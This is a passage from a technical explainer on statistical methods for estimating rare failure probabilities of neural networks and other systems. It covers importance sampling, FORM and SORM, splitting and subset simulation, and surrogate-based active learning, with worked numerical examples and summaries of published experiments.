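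The true probability is about 0.47, nearly 15,000 times FORM's estimate. Each squared input averages 1, so the sum of the 783 inputs that looked irrelevant averages 783. Multiplied by 0.005, that contributes 3.915 of the 4 needed for failure, so under typical noise u₁ only has to exceed about 0.085. More exactly, u₁ plus the weighted sum is close to a normal variable with mean 3.915 and standard deviation 1.019, which exceeds 4 in 47% of draws.

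The gradient at the design point doesn't reflect the bending, because the derivative of each squared term is zero there. SORM does account for it. Every curvature is −0.01, so each of the 783 factors is 1/√0.96, or about 1.02. Together they multiply the FORM estimate by 8.7 million, giving an impossible probability of about 276. The curvatures are correct, since g is exactly quadratic. The error comes from the exponential approximation, which is accurate only for small t, and here t averages −3.9.

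Both methods describe the boundary near the design point, which is far from where random noise typically falls. In the earlier pixel example, the design point is at a distance of 4 from the origin, while typical noise has a length of about 28. The density is higher at the design point than at any other failing input, but a region's probability is density multiplied by volume, and nearly all the volume lies much further out. This does no harm if the boundary is flat, because the plane through the design point is still the right boundary at a distance of 28. But if the boundary curves slightly in hundreds of directions, the small bends add up and can make the estimate wrong.

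Importance sampling with a normal proposal centred on the design point still gives an unbiased estimate, and almost every draw fails. But most of these draws have u₁ near 4, while failures under p mostly have much smaller values, so coverage is poor. The relative variance per test is about 1,250, compared with 1.14 for plain sampling. The tester would therefore need roughly 125,000 tests for a 10% error, compared with 114 under plain sampling. A few hundred plain random tests are worth running before trusting a design point in high dimension, and here they would have revealed the failure rate immediately.

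### Sampling around successful attacks

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to direct importance sampling towards the inputs where a network is vulnerable. They use the attack to decide where to sample and estimate the failure probability from the samples, so the estimate no longer depends on the boundary being flat. They compared the method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, and report accurate estimates for various models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They acknowledge that the method depends on effective attacks and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs.

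Success at MNIST size may seem surprising, given how quickly the importance weights collapsed when a proposal for 784 pixels was 10% too wide. Moving the centre of the proposal is much safer than changing its width. If the proposal is a standard normal moved to the design point, the weight is

$$w(u) = e^{\beta^2/2 \,-\, \beta\,(\alpha\cdot u)}$$

which depends on the noise in only one direction. With a flat boundary and β = 4, the relative variance is 4.5 in 784 dimensions, just as it was in one.

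Importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling if the attack gets the direction to the most likely failure wrong, while an error in distance matters much less. Suppose the boundary is flat, at a distance of 4, and the attack returns a boundary point at a distance of 5. That point lies 4 units in the right direction and 3 units sideways. The sideways shift multiplies the mean squared weight by e⁹, or about 8,100, and raises the relative variance to about 45,000, compared with 31,600 for plain sampling. If the attack instead overshoots to 5 in exactly the right direction, the relative variance is only about 7.

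The curved example suggests one reason for the limit on image size. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528. In the example, 783 coefficients of 0.005 almost cancelled a safety margin of 4. At ImageNet size, coefficients of less than 0.00003 would have the same effect, and such a small bend is very hard to detect from the design point.

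### Covering the failure set with several points

A single attack finds one point, so a proposal built from it may cover only one of several failure regions, as in the two-sided example. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022; first preprint 2020) solves this problem for certain models by finding every point that the proposal needs, which it calls *dominating points*.

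In standard normal units, each dominating point a defines a half-space, which is everything beyond the plane that passes through a perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. Together, the half-spaces must contain the whole failure set. Each dominating point must also be the failing input nearest the origin within its own half-space, and no point may be redundant. If the failure set is convex, the design point alone is enough.

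The search removes one half-space at a time:

1. Find the failing input nearest the origin and add it to the list.
2. Exclude its half-space.
3. Find the nearest failing input in what is left, add it to the list and exclude its half-space too.
4. Stop when no failing input remains.

The proposal is then an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the r points of the list. To see why this works, take a failing input u in the half-space of point a. The proposal density at u is at least 1/r times that of the component centred on a, so

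$$w(u) \le r\, e^{-\|a\|^2/2 \,-\, a\cdot(u-a)} \le r\, e^{-\|a\|^2/2}$$

The second inequality holds because a·(u − a) is never negative inside the half-space. In the two-sided example, the dominating points are 4 and −4, and no failing draw can have a weight above 0.00067. With the proposal N(4,1) alone, a draw at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion.

Each search has to return the true nearest failing input, which a gradient-based attack cannot guarantee. Bai and colleagues therefore use *mixed-integer programming*, a kind of exact optimisation in which some variables may take only whole values. A ReLU turns its input s into y = max(s, 0). If s always lies between known bounds l and h, with l negative and h positive, one can write the unit as

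$$y \ge s,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le s - l(1-z),\quad y \le hz,\quad z\in\{0,1\}$$

When z = 1 these conditions force y = s, and when z = 0 they force y = 0. The whole network can then be written as linear conditions with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU. The program minimises the squared distance from the origin, subject to those conditions and the requirement that the network fails. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, also fits this form. Its yes-or-no variables indicate which side of each threshold the input falls on, which determines each tree's output.

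Bai and colleagues prove that the mixture is efficient for Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear models. As the failure threshold rises, P falls exponentially, but the number of tests needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially. They tried the method on classifiers that use ten features of each telescope image, adding Gaussian noise to a correctly classified example. The search found 53 dominating points for a random forest of ten trees and 217 for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. With 50,000 samples per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow. Narrow intervals can mislead when the search misses a failure region, as in the earlier examples, but this search was designed to leave no failing input uncovered.

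Solving these programs takes a lot of computation. Like formal verification, it is NP-hard, and a modern image classifier has millions of units, compared with forty in this network.

### Leaving out the lesser points

A year after the preprint, much the same team argued in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) that a tester can often omit most of the dominating points. They attribute the apparent need for those points to the use of variance as the measure of quality. One of their examples, adapted to the numbers used here, is a system that fails when x > 4 or x < −8. The proposal N(4,1) misses the second region, and its relative variance is about 3 × 10¹¹. But that region accounts for only one part in 50 billion of the failure probability. The variance comes entirely from draws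 below −8, which have a chance of about 10⁻³³ each, so any feasible experiment would give an excellent estimate.

Their alternative criterion, *probabilistic efficiency*, requires the estimate to be close to P with high probability after a moderate number of samples. They prove that a proposal meets this criterion if it includes the most significant dominating points, which in the Gaussian case are those nearest the origin.

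They tested the idea on an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of about 95%. They added Gaussian noise to one image, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and they stopped the search there without knowing how many remained. They built proposal distributions from 1 to 41 of these points and drew 100,000 samples from each. The estimates hardly differed, and they agreed with plain sampling of ten million inputs wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals.

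In a smaller experiment on random walks, with a probability near 10⁻⁷, the proposal with only the nearest point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸. The proposal with all ten points gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a wider margin of 1.12 × 10⁻⁸, because the extra points drew samples away from where most of the probability was.

The agreement with plain sampling is good evidence for that one image and that small network, but not for the rarest settings, which had no independent check. The proof applies in the limit as failures become ever rarer. At a fixed noise level, the more distant points can matter a great deal when there are many of them. Suppose one flat failure region begins at a distance of 4 and ten others, in perpendicular directions, begin at 4.5. Together the ten have a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, slightly more than the nearest one, so a proposal built on the nearest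 point alone would usually miss about half the total. If the noise were halved, the distances would double to 8 and 9, and the ten would add only 0.2% to the probability of the nearest region. Bai and colleagues describe their criterion as a complement to the older ones and consider it safer to use all the dominating points when a tester can find them.

Later methods have tried to avoid the exact search. Arief, Cen and colleagues proposed Deep Importance Sampling for autonomous vehicles, which uses a deep neural network to find an efficient proposal distribution. They were responding to an earlier approach that guaranteed correctness but gave only an upper bound on the risk, which limited its practical use. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) claims that surrogates easily overcome the limitations of FORM and SORM, provided they locate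 the failure boundary accurately. This is hard to do when the input is an image with hundreds of pixels.

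## Reaching rare failures in stages

A tester can also reach rare failures through a series of easier conditions, without a proposal distribution or a design point. For example, one random input in ten might bring the network somewhat closer to failure, and one in ten of those might bring it closer still. Multiplying the shares from every stage up to failure gives the failure probability. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described this method, *splitting*, in 1951 for problems of particle transmission. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the engineering version, subset simulation, in a 2001 paper. The method uses no importance weights, so it avoids the weight collapse that high dimension can cause.

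### From one threshold to the next

For falling thresholds b₁ > b₂ > … > b_K = 0, the failure probability factorises exactly:

$$P = \Pr(g \le b_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr(g \le b_k \mid g \le b_{k-1})$$

In the example where x is standard normal and the system fails when x > 4, thresholds that each keep a tenth of the remaining inputs lie at x = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the inputs above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

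A tester rarely knows such thresholds in advance. The adaptive version that Webb and colleagues used sets them from the samples:

1. Draw N inputs from p and compute g for each.
2. Set the threshold so that the lowest 10% of the g values lie at or below it. If it has dropped below zero, use zero. Record the share of samples that meet it.
3. If the threshold is zero, multiply all the recorded shares and stop.
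4. Otherwise, discard the samples above the threshold and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
5. Move each copy through M steps of a Markov chain, rejecting any step that would take g above the threshold. Return to step 2.

Without the chain steps, the batch would soon consist of copies of a few inputs. The steps must also preserve the input distribution, restricted to the inputs that meet the threshold. For standard normal inputs, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use the proposal

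$$x' = \frac{x + s\,z}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad z \sim N(0, I)$$

The division keeps the variance at 1, so x′ is standard normal whenever x is. If x′ does not meet the threshold, the sample stays where it was. The number s controls the step size, and very small and very large values are both inefficient. With the threshold at x = 3.09 and a sample at 3.2, 46% of proposals meet the threshold if s = 0.3, but each moves the sample only slightly. If s = 3, the moves are large, but only 1.4% of proposals meet the threshold.

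If the network has no failing inputs, the threshold moves towards the lowest value that g can take and never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor, P_min, and they stop and report zero once the running product of shares drops below it, since the product can only fall. In one experiment the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A result of zero doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the chains may have missed a failure. A positive result is firmer evidence, because the final batch contains actual failing inputs.

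### Accuracy and cost

Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is unbiased if the samples at each stage are perfect draws from the restricted distribution and g varies continuously, so that two samples almost never have the same value of g. In practice, the chains meet the first condition only approximately. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a bias of order 1/N for subset simulation when the thresholds are chosen from the samples. As N grows, this bias soon becomes negligible compared with the random scatter, which shrinks only as 1/√N.

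To calculate the scatter, suppose that the stages are independent and that a share p_k of the samples survives stage k. The relative variances of the stages then add up, to a good approximation:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{N\,p_k}$$

For P = 10⁻⁶ with 10,000 samples and a 10% survival rate, there are six stages, each contributing 9/10,000. The total is 0.0054, a relative error of 7.3%. The batch has to move five times, and with 1,000 chain steps per sample that takes 5 × 10⁷ network calls. Plain sampling would need 1.9 × 10⁸ calls for the same accuracy, less than four times as many. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer:

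| Failure probability | Stages | Ideal relative error | Calls, splitting | Calls, plain sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 7.3% | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 4-fold |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 9.0% | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1,500-fold |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 10.4% | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 9.3 × 10¹³ | 840,000-fold |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, splitting needs one more stage, while plain sampling needs ten times as many samples. Nearly all the calls in splitting come from the chain steps. If 20 steps per sample were enough instead of 1,000, the estimate at 10⁻⁶ would take only about a million calls. But chains that are too short leave the samples correlated, which makes the real error larger than the ideal one.

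### Splitting on image classifiers

Webb and colleagues' work was the first major application of splitting to neural networks. On the car-trajectory network, which has only six inputs, splitting found every property that could be violated and correctly returned zero for the other 328. Splitting and plain sampling agreed where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Changing the batch size from 1,000 to 100,000 made no discernible difference. Raising the survival rate from 10% to 25% or 50% biased the estimates for rarer violations and made chain length matter more.

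They then tested image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units, adding uniform noise to single images. On MNIST, the estimates were acceptable with 250 chain steps per sample and highly accurate with 1,000. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input dimensions and needed longer chains, of up to 2,000 steps. Each estimate took a few minutes, compared with twenty minutes for five billion plain samples. Splitting therefore needs more computation in high dimensions, but the amount grows much more slowly than it does for importance sampling with a badly fitted proposal.

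The largest network in the study was a DenseNet that classifies small photographs into 100 categories. Memory limited the batch to 300 samples. A single run of that size has an ideal relative error of 42% at P = 10⁻⁶, which is small enough to estimate the order of magnitude. The estimates took five to fifteen minutes and agreed with those from an hour of plain sampling.

Another experiment followed an MNIST classifier during training to resist noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, where 1 is the full range from black to white. The failure probability under noise of 0.2 fell as intended, but under noise of 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The verification method that Webb and colleagues used for comparison ran out of memory at both noise levels, so it could not have revealed this change.

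### A test with two samples

Tit, Furon and Rousset turned splitting into a statistical test of whether P lies below an acceptable level. In each round, their algorithm removes only the worst sample, replaces it with a copy of another, and moves the copy through t chain steps.

If every replacement is an independent draw from the restricted distribution, each removal reduces the remaining probability by a fraction of roughly 1/N. The number of removals before all the samples fail then follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/P). The tester picks a critical probability p_c and an error rate α, then calculates a number of removals m such that, if P is at least p_c, the probability that any sample has still not failed after m removals is at most α. The network passes the test if at least one sample has still not failed after m removals.

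For p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, two samples and 167 removals are enough. With 40 chain steps per replacement, that is about 6,700 network calls. If the replacements are independent, the error rate is exact for any number of samples, even two, a guarantee that Webb and colleagues did not offer. For real chains, Tit and colleagues prove only that the error rate approaches α as t grows.

They report a saving of four orders of magnitude over Webb and colleagues' typical settings. That figure is per round, and each of Webb and colleagues' rounds makes more progress because it removes 90% of the samples instead of just one. Over a whole run down to a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰, the saving is closer to 3,500-fold.

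Two samples can be enough to support a decision, but they don't give a usable estimate. If P is 10⁻³⁰, a typical run takes 138 removals, and each removal halves the estimate, so the result is near 10⁻⁴². The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a few runs give very high values.

Tit and colleagues tried the test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They tested five safety properties for each network, 225 cases in all, with p_c set at 10⁻⁵⁰. A formal verifier, ERAN, decided 219 of the cases, and the test agreed with it in 210. In the other nine, the test passed networks that ERAN had not certified. Tit and colleagues attribute this to p_c not being low enough, which would mean that these failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. They also report that ten repetitions gave identical decisions. Chains stuck in the wrong place could produce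 the same pattern, and a test with two samples is especially vulnerable to this because both descend from a single initial draw after the first removal.

On MNIST with noise of 0.1, 85% of images passed the test, while the verifier DeepPoly could prove only 22% of them safe. The true share of images with no failing noise pattern lies between these two figures. The test also works on large photographs. With p_c at 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged between 1,000 and 1,550 network calls per ImageNet photograph. The classifier ResNet50 passed on 81% of 100 photographs at a noise level of 0.02 and on 59% at 0.06.

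### Moving the samples with gradients

Most random steps in a space of 784 pixels do little to bring the network closer to failure. The gradient of g indicates which directions do, but a hard threshold makes it difficult to use, because the restricted density drops abruptly to zero at the threshold. In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues replace the threshold with a gradual penalty:

$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\beta \max(g(x),\,0)}$$

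At β = 0 this is the input distribution, and as β grows it approaches the input distribution restricted to failures. The algorithm raises β in stages. Each increase, from β to β′, multiplies the estimate by the average of exp(−(β′ − β) max(g, 0)) over the current samples. Between increases, the samples move by steps such as the Langevin proposal

$$x' = x + h\,\nabla \log \pi_\beta(x) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I)$$

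where h sets the step size. The gradient term pulls each sample towards failure and towards inputs that are likely under p. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects for the error of taking finite steps.

On an MNIST network with a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 chain steps per stage for its estimates to average the right value on a logarithmic scale. The gradient method needed about ten, and its estimates varied much less. For a simple linear model, the gradient method's advantage was small at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and clear at 10⁻¹². The reference value for MNIST came from a long run of the gradient method itself, though the other methods also approached it when they had enough steps.

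Tit and colleagues also tested two ImageNet classifiers, each on one photograph. The reference probabilities were 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for MobileNetV2 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for ResNet18. Webb and colleagues' method returned zero for ResNet18, but it was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it ran with at most 512 samples on ImageNet, while the original experiments on small networks used 10,000.

Tit and colleagues prove that, for a given schedule of β, their estimator is unbiased however few steps the chains take. But short chains gave estimates that were orders of magnitude too low, because the correct average again depends on very rare high values. It is therefore worth lengthening the chains until the estimate stops rising.

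Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting with Langevin steps to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of to its text input. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of activations, so they fit a distribution to data. Their estimate is unbiased only to the extent that this fitted distribution is right, which is hard to check in the far tail, where the failures are.

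### When the thresholds lead the wrong way

Splitting depends on the performance function decreasing along the way to failure. Suppose that x is standard normal, that the system fails when x > 5 or x < −4, and that g = 5 − x for x ≥ −4 and g = −1 below that. The total failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it lies below −4, but g increases as x falls toward −4. The first threshold keeps the samples above x = 1.28.

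With 10,000 initial samples, 73% of runs have none below −4. In these runs, a chain could reach that region later only by jumping across the whole middle of the distribution in one step, which is practically impossible with moderate step sizes. Their estimates agree closely with one another, at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but are 110 times too low. Most of the other runs have a single initial sample below −4. It meets every threshold, so its copies multiply about tenfold per stage, and the estimate ends near 10⁻⁴, three times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester who does three runs has a 39% chance of never seeing the larger failure region.

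The same thing could happen with a simulated car if g were based mainly on the gap to the vehicle ahead. Splitting would select drives in which the car followed more and more closely, and would discard those in which it was about to overlook a pedestrian. One precaution is to make a tenth of the chain steps fresh draws from p. In the example above, with 1,000 steps per sample, the fresh draws in the first round amount to a plain random test of a million inputs, and about 30 of them would land below −4. The precaution therefore only helps with failures common enough for such a test to find.

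Chains can also get stuck even when g is a reasonable guide. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn that if there are several failure regions, the samples may stay trapped in one part of the input space and give an inaccurate estimate. When samples are discarded, a small batch can by chance lose all those near one region, and the chains may then be unable to reach it again. Kanjilal and Bect choose the intermediate conditions so that every stage keeps samples in several directions.

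The method needs a performance function that varies among the passing samples. If g only records pass or fail, these samples all tie and the first threshold cannot separate them. Partial ties also break the continuity condition for unbiasedness, a problem that *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) addresses. Ties are easy to create by accident. In 32-bit arithmetic, a classifier's output probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17, so a margin computed from probabilities can be constant over large regions where the raw scores still vary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies subset simulation to prompts, and one of its performance functions is based on the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). This length is always a whole number, and small changes to the underlying random variables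 may leave the prompt unchanged.

Wang and colleagues learn a performance function from labelled examples of failures and normal inputs when no natural one exists. A network maps inputs to a space that separates the two groups, and a score measures how close each input lies to the failures. On 100 MNIST images with an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³, the five best scoring methods gave average estimates within 0.3% of that value. Standard subset simulation gave 9.6 × 10⁻³, about 2.4 times that value, but they attribute the error to a badly set threshold, so the comparison is weak evidence against the standard method. The failures also weren't rare, since plain sampling could estimate their probability to within 10% from about 25,000 tests.

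Wang and colleagues also prove that, if no stage overestimates its share on average, the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. This bound can help show that a network is unsafe, but it doesn't limit underestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to release a network, and splitting usually produces them when it misses a failure region.

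Learning a score for generated text is harder. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score for a half-written answer is the chance that it will end in failure. Before the first word, this chance is the probability that the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it is difficult because there are so few failures to learn from. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid training a separate proposal by using the language model's internal representations to decide which partial answers get more samples.

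## Choosing the next test with a surrogate model

Splitting and importance sampling both run the network thousands or millions of times. When each run is a long driving simulation, or a person has to judge each output, testers may be able to run only a few hundred tests. They then fit a surrogate to the results so far and use its predictions to choose the next input and to estimate the failure probability P.

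A surrogate is worthwhile only if running a test takes much longer than predicting its result with the surrogate. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. After 500 tests, computing its uncertainty at one new input takes about 250,000 multiplications. The MNIST classifier that Webb and colleagues tested, with two hidden layers of 256 units, takes about 270,000 for a forward pass, so the tester might as well run the network. If a person spends a minute judging each output, 500 tests take a little over eight hours, and the surrogate's computing time hardly matters.

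### A prediction with an uncertainty

*Gaussian-process regression* treats g as an unknown function and gives every input a predicted value and a standard deviation. Engineers call it Kriging, after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige. The user supplies a prior mean m and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which is the assumed covariance between the values of g at two inputs. A common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

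where s is the typical size of the variation in g and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar values. After n tests with results y, the prediction and its variance at a new input x are

$$\mu(x) = m + k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}(y-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}k(x)$$

Here K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the tested inputs, and k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each tested input. At a tested input, μ equals the measured value and σ is zero. Far from all tested inputs, μ returns to m and σ rises to s. If the assumptions hold, g(x) is normally distributed around μ(x), so x fails with probability Φ(−μ/σ).

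The formula for σ contains the locations of the tests but not their results. The results affect σ only through s and ℓ, which the software usually fits to the data. A surrogate can therefore give a small σ where its prediction is badly wrong.

### AK-MCS

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published AK-MCS, which combines active learning, Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation, in 2011. Dang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another Bayesian active learning reliability analysis method*, describe it as the cornerstone of many later methods. It works as follows:

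1. Draw a large pool of candidate inputs from p, without running the network on them.
2. Run the network on a small first design, meaning a few inputs spread over the pool.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results and compute μ and σ for every candidate.
4. Compute the learning function U(x) = |μ(x)|/σ(x) for every candidate.
5. If the smallest U is at least 2, stop and report the share of candidates with μ ≤ 0. Otherwise, run the network on the candidate with the smallest U and return to step 3.

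U is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and zero. It is small if a candidate lies near the predicted failure boundary or if no tests have been run nearby. If the surrogate's predictive distribution is correct, the surrogate gives the wrong sign, and so misclassifies the candidate, with probability Φ(−U), which is 2.3% at U = 2.

The pool has to be as large as a plain random sample because the estimate is a share of the pool. The method saves computation by running the network on very few of the candidates.

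### Three rounds on one input

Suppose again that x is standard normal and the system fails when x > 4, but let the performance function be curved:

$$g(x) = \frac{64 - x^3}{16}$$

The pool has 3.2 million candidates, and the highest is at x = 5. The first design consists of tests at x = −3, 0 and 3, where g is 5.69, 4 and 2.31. None of them fails.

A random-walk kernel keeps the arithmetic simple. It makes μ a straight line between neighbouring tests and constant beyond the last one. The scale is fixed at 1, which is close to the best fit for the first three tests, although AK-MCS would normally refit it in every round. At a point x beyond the last test, σ is then the square root of the distance from x to that test. Between neighbouring tests at a and b, σ is √((x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)).

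Beyond x = 3, the prediction stays at 2.31 while σ grows, so U falls to 1.64 at x = 5. This is the smallest U in the pool, so the algorithm runs its first extra test there.

| Round | Input tested | U before the test | Result g | New predicted boundary | Estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.64 | −3.81 | 3.76 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 3.76 | about 0 | 0.69 | 3.95 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 3.95 | about 0 | 0.16 | 3.99 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

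After six tests, the estimate is 5% above the true value of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The algorithm would continue, because about 150 candidates near the predicted boundary still have U below 2. A smoother kernel would usually bring them above that threshold in fewer tests.

With a pool of only 10,000 candidates, AK-MCS would probably have stopped after three tests and reported a failure probability of zero. After the first design, U drops below 2 only beyond x = 4.34, and there is a 93% chance that none of the 10,000 candidates lies that far out. The first three tests did not show how steeply g falls beyond x = 3.

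### Other rules for choosing and stopping

U doesn't measure how much a test would reveal. Suppose one candidate has μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, and another has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The first has the smaller U (0.1 against 0.5), but the surrogate already predicts g there to within a few hundredths. *Expected feasibility*, a learning function that Barron Bichon and colleagues introduced in 2008, is the average of max(2σ − |g|, 0) over the values that g might take at the candidate. It equals σ times a function of U that falls from 1.22 at U = 0 to 0.38 at U = 2. The second candidate therefore scores over 90 times as high as the first.

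A dense pool makes this weakness of U worse. Vořechovský (2025), in *Reliability Analysis of Performance Functions via Adaptive Sequential Sampling*, objects that U keeps selecting candidates where μ is almost zero and so spends too many tests in areas that the search has already explored. His method uses the surrogate only to discard candidates with U of 1 or more. From the rest, it picks the candidate c with the largest

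$$\psi = \sqrt{p(c)\,p(s)}\;\, l^{\,d}$$

where s is the nearest tested input, l is the distance to it and d is the number of input variables. This is roughly the probability of the region that the new test would classify. He suggests stopping when ψ falls below, for example, a hundredth of the estimated failure probability.

The stopping rule U ≥ 2 has a similar problem, because it limits the error at each candidate but not the error in P. If all 3.2 million candidates had a U of exactly 2, the surrogate would get about 73,000 signs wrong on average, while the pool contains only about 100 true failures. In practice, most candidates have a much larger U. The rule can also be too strict, since a single doubtful candidate keeps the search going even though getting its sign wrong would change the estimate by only about 1%.

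Dang and colleagues base their stopping rule on the estimate itself. Let π(x) = Φ(−μ/σ) be the predicted chance that x fails. If x does fail, which has probability π, the prediction was off by 1 − π. If it does not, which has probability 1 − π, the prediction was off by π. The average error at x is therefore 2π(1 − π), and adding up over all inputs gives a bound on the expected error in the failure probability:

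$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|P - \hat P\big| \;\le\; 2\int \pi(x)\,\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad \hat P = \int \pi(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The search stops once this bound is small enough compared with the estimate. In the example, P̂ is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ after round three, and the bound is still about 90% of P̂. Inputs between 0 and 3 account for roughly three-quarters of the bound. Under the surrogate, each has at most about a 1 in 4,500 chance of failing, but they are far more common than inputs near 4. They also raise P̂ above the 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the table, which counts only candidates with μ ≤ 0. After the first design, when the surrogate predicts no failures, π is small for almost every input, so the bound is nearly twice the estimate. This rule would therefore have continued the search where AK-MCS with the small pool stopped and reported zero.

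The method for sampling from the surrogate also matters. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, AK-MCS would need a pool of about 10¹¹ candidates, which is too many to evaluate even with a surrogate. In a 2022 benchmark, Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret compared 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, learning function and stopping rule on 20 problems, with more than 12,000 runs. They emphasised the importance of combining surrogates with more advanced sampling methods, such as subset simulation.

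### A runway detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* reports the main test of this approach on machine learning. Researchers from Stanford and the aviation company Xwing studied a convolutional neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. A failure is an image in which the network misses the runway.

The search varied two properties of the scene instead of its pixels. The glide slope, which is the angle of the aircraft's descent, ranged from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For each pair of values, the flight simulator X-Plane produced an image and the network processed it. The input distribution gave the glide slope a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and made short distances more likely than long ones.

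Each test gives only a hit or a miss, so the performance function has no graded values to fit. The researchers fitted the Gaussian process on a logit scale, log(f/(1 − f)), and converted its output back into a predicted chance of failure f̂(x) between 0 and 1. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so this requires replacing them with values slightly inside that range.

Each round t chose three tests, one by each of these rules:

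- *Uncertainty exploration* takes the input with the largest σ(x) p(x)^{1/(αt)}, where α is a constant. The exponent shrinks as the rounds go on, so the search begins with likely inputs and gradually spreads over the whole range.
- *Boundary refinement* takes the input with the largest [f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ] p^{1/(αt)}. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the predicted chance of failure is one half.
- *Failure region sampling* draws an input at random from p, restricted to the region where f̂ + 0.1σ is at least one half. This approximates the ideal proposal q*.

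After 333 rounds, the network had failed 571 of 999 tests. Random testing would have found about six failures. The final estimate of P was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which the search had nearly reached after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 tests to get within 10%, roughly 17 to 40 times as many as the search, if the estimate is right. The researchers computed the estimate entirely from the surrogate, on a 500 × 500 grid, and had no independent value to check it against. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the chosen input distribution.

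The evidence that the three rules are accurate comes from test functions whose failure probabilities are known. One of these functions imitates the shape of the runway detector's failure region. With 999 tests, the rules estimated that function's failure probability to within 0.7%. The same Gaussian process had errors of 26% to 58% when fitted to evenly spread or random inputs.

Another experiment tested each rule alone, with 90 tests, on a function with two separate square failure regions. Exploration had an error of 4.4% and failure region sampling 22%. Boundary refinement had an error of 94% because it stayed in one region. All three together had an error of 3.6%. Most of the accuracy in the total therefore came from exploration, which finds few failures by itself. The other two rules mainly supplied more failing inputs and more likely ones, which help engineers fix the network.

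### Using the same tests twice

A common procedure uses some of the tests to fit a surrogate, builds a proposal distribution from it, and uses the remaining tests for importance sampling. Most of the tests used for fitting never contribute to the final estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* presents kernel density estimation adaptive importance sampling (KDE-AIS), which uses every test both to fit the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability.

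Before testing begins, the method draws ten million pilot inputs from p. Each round then has four steps:

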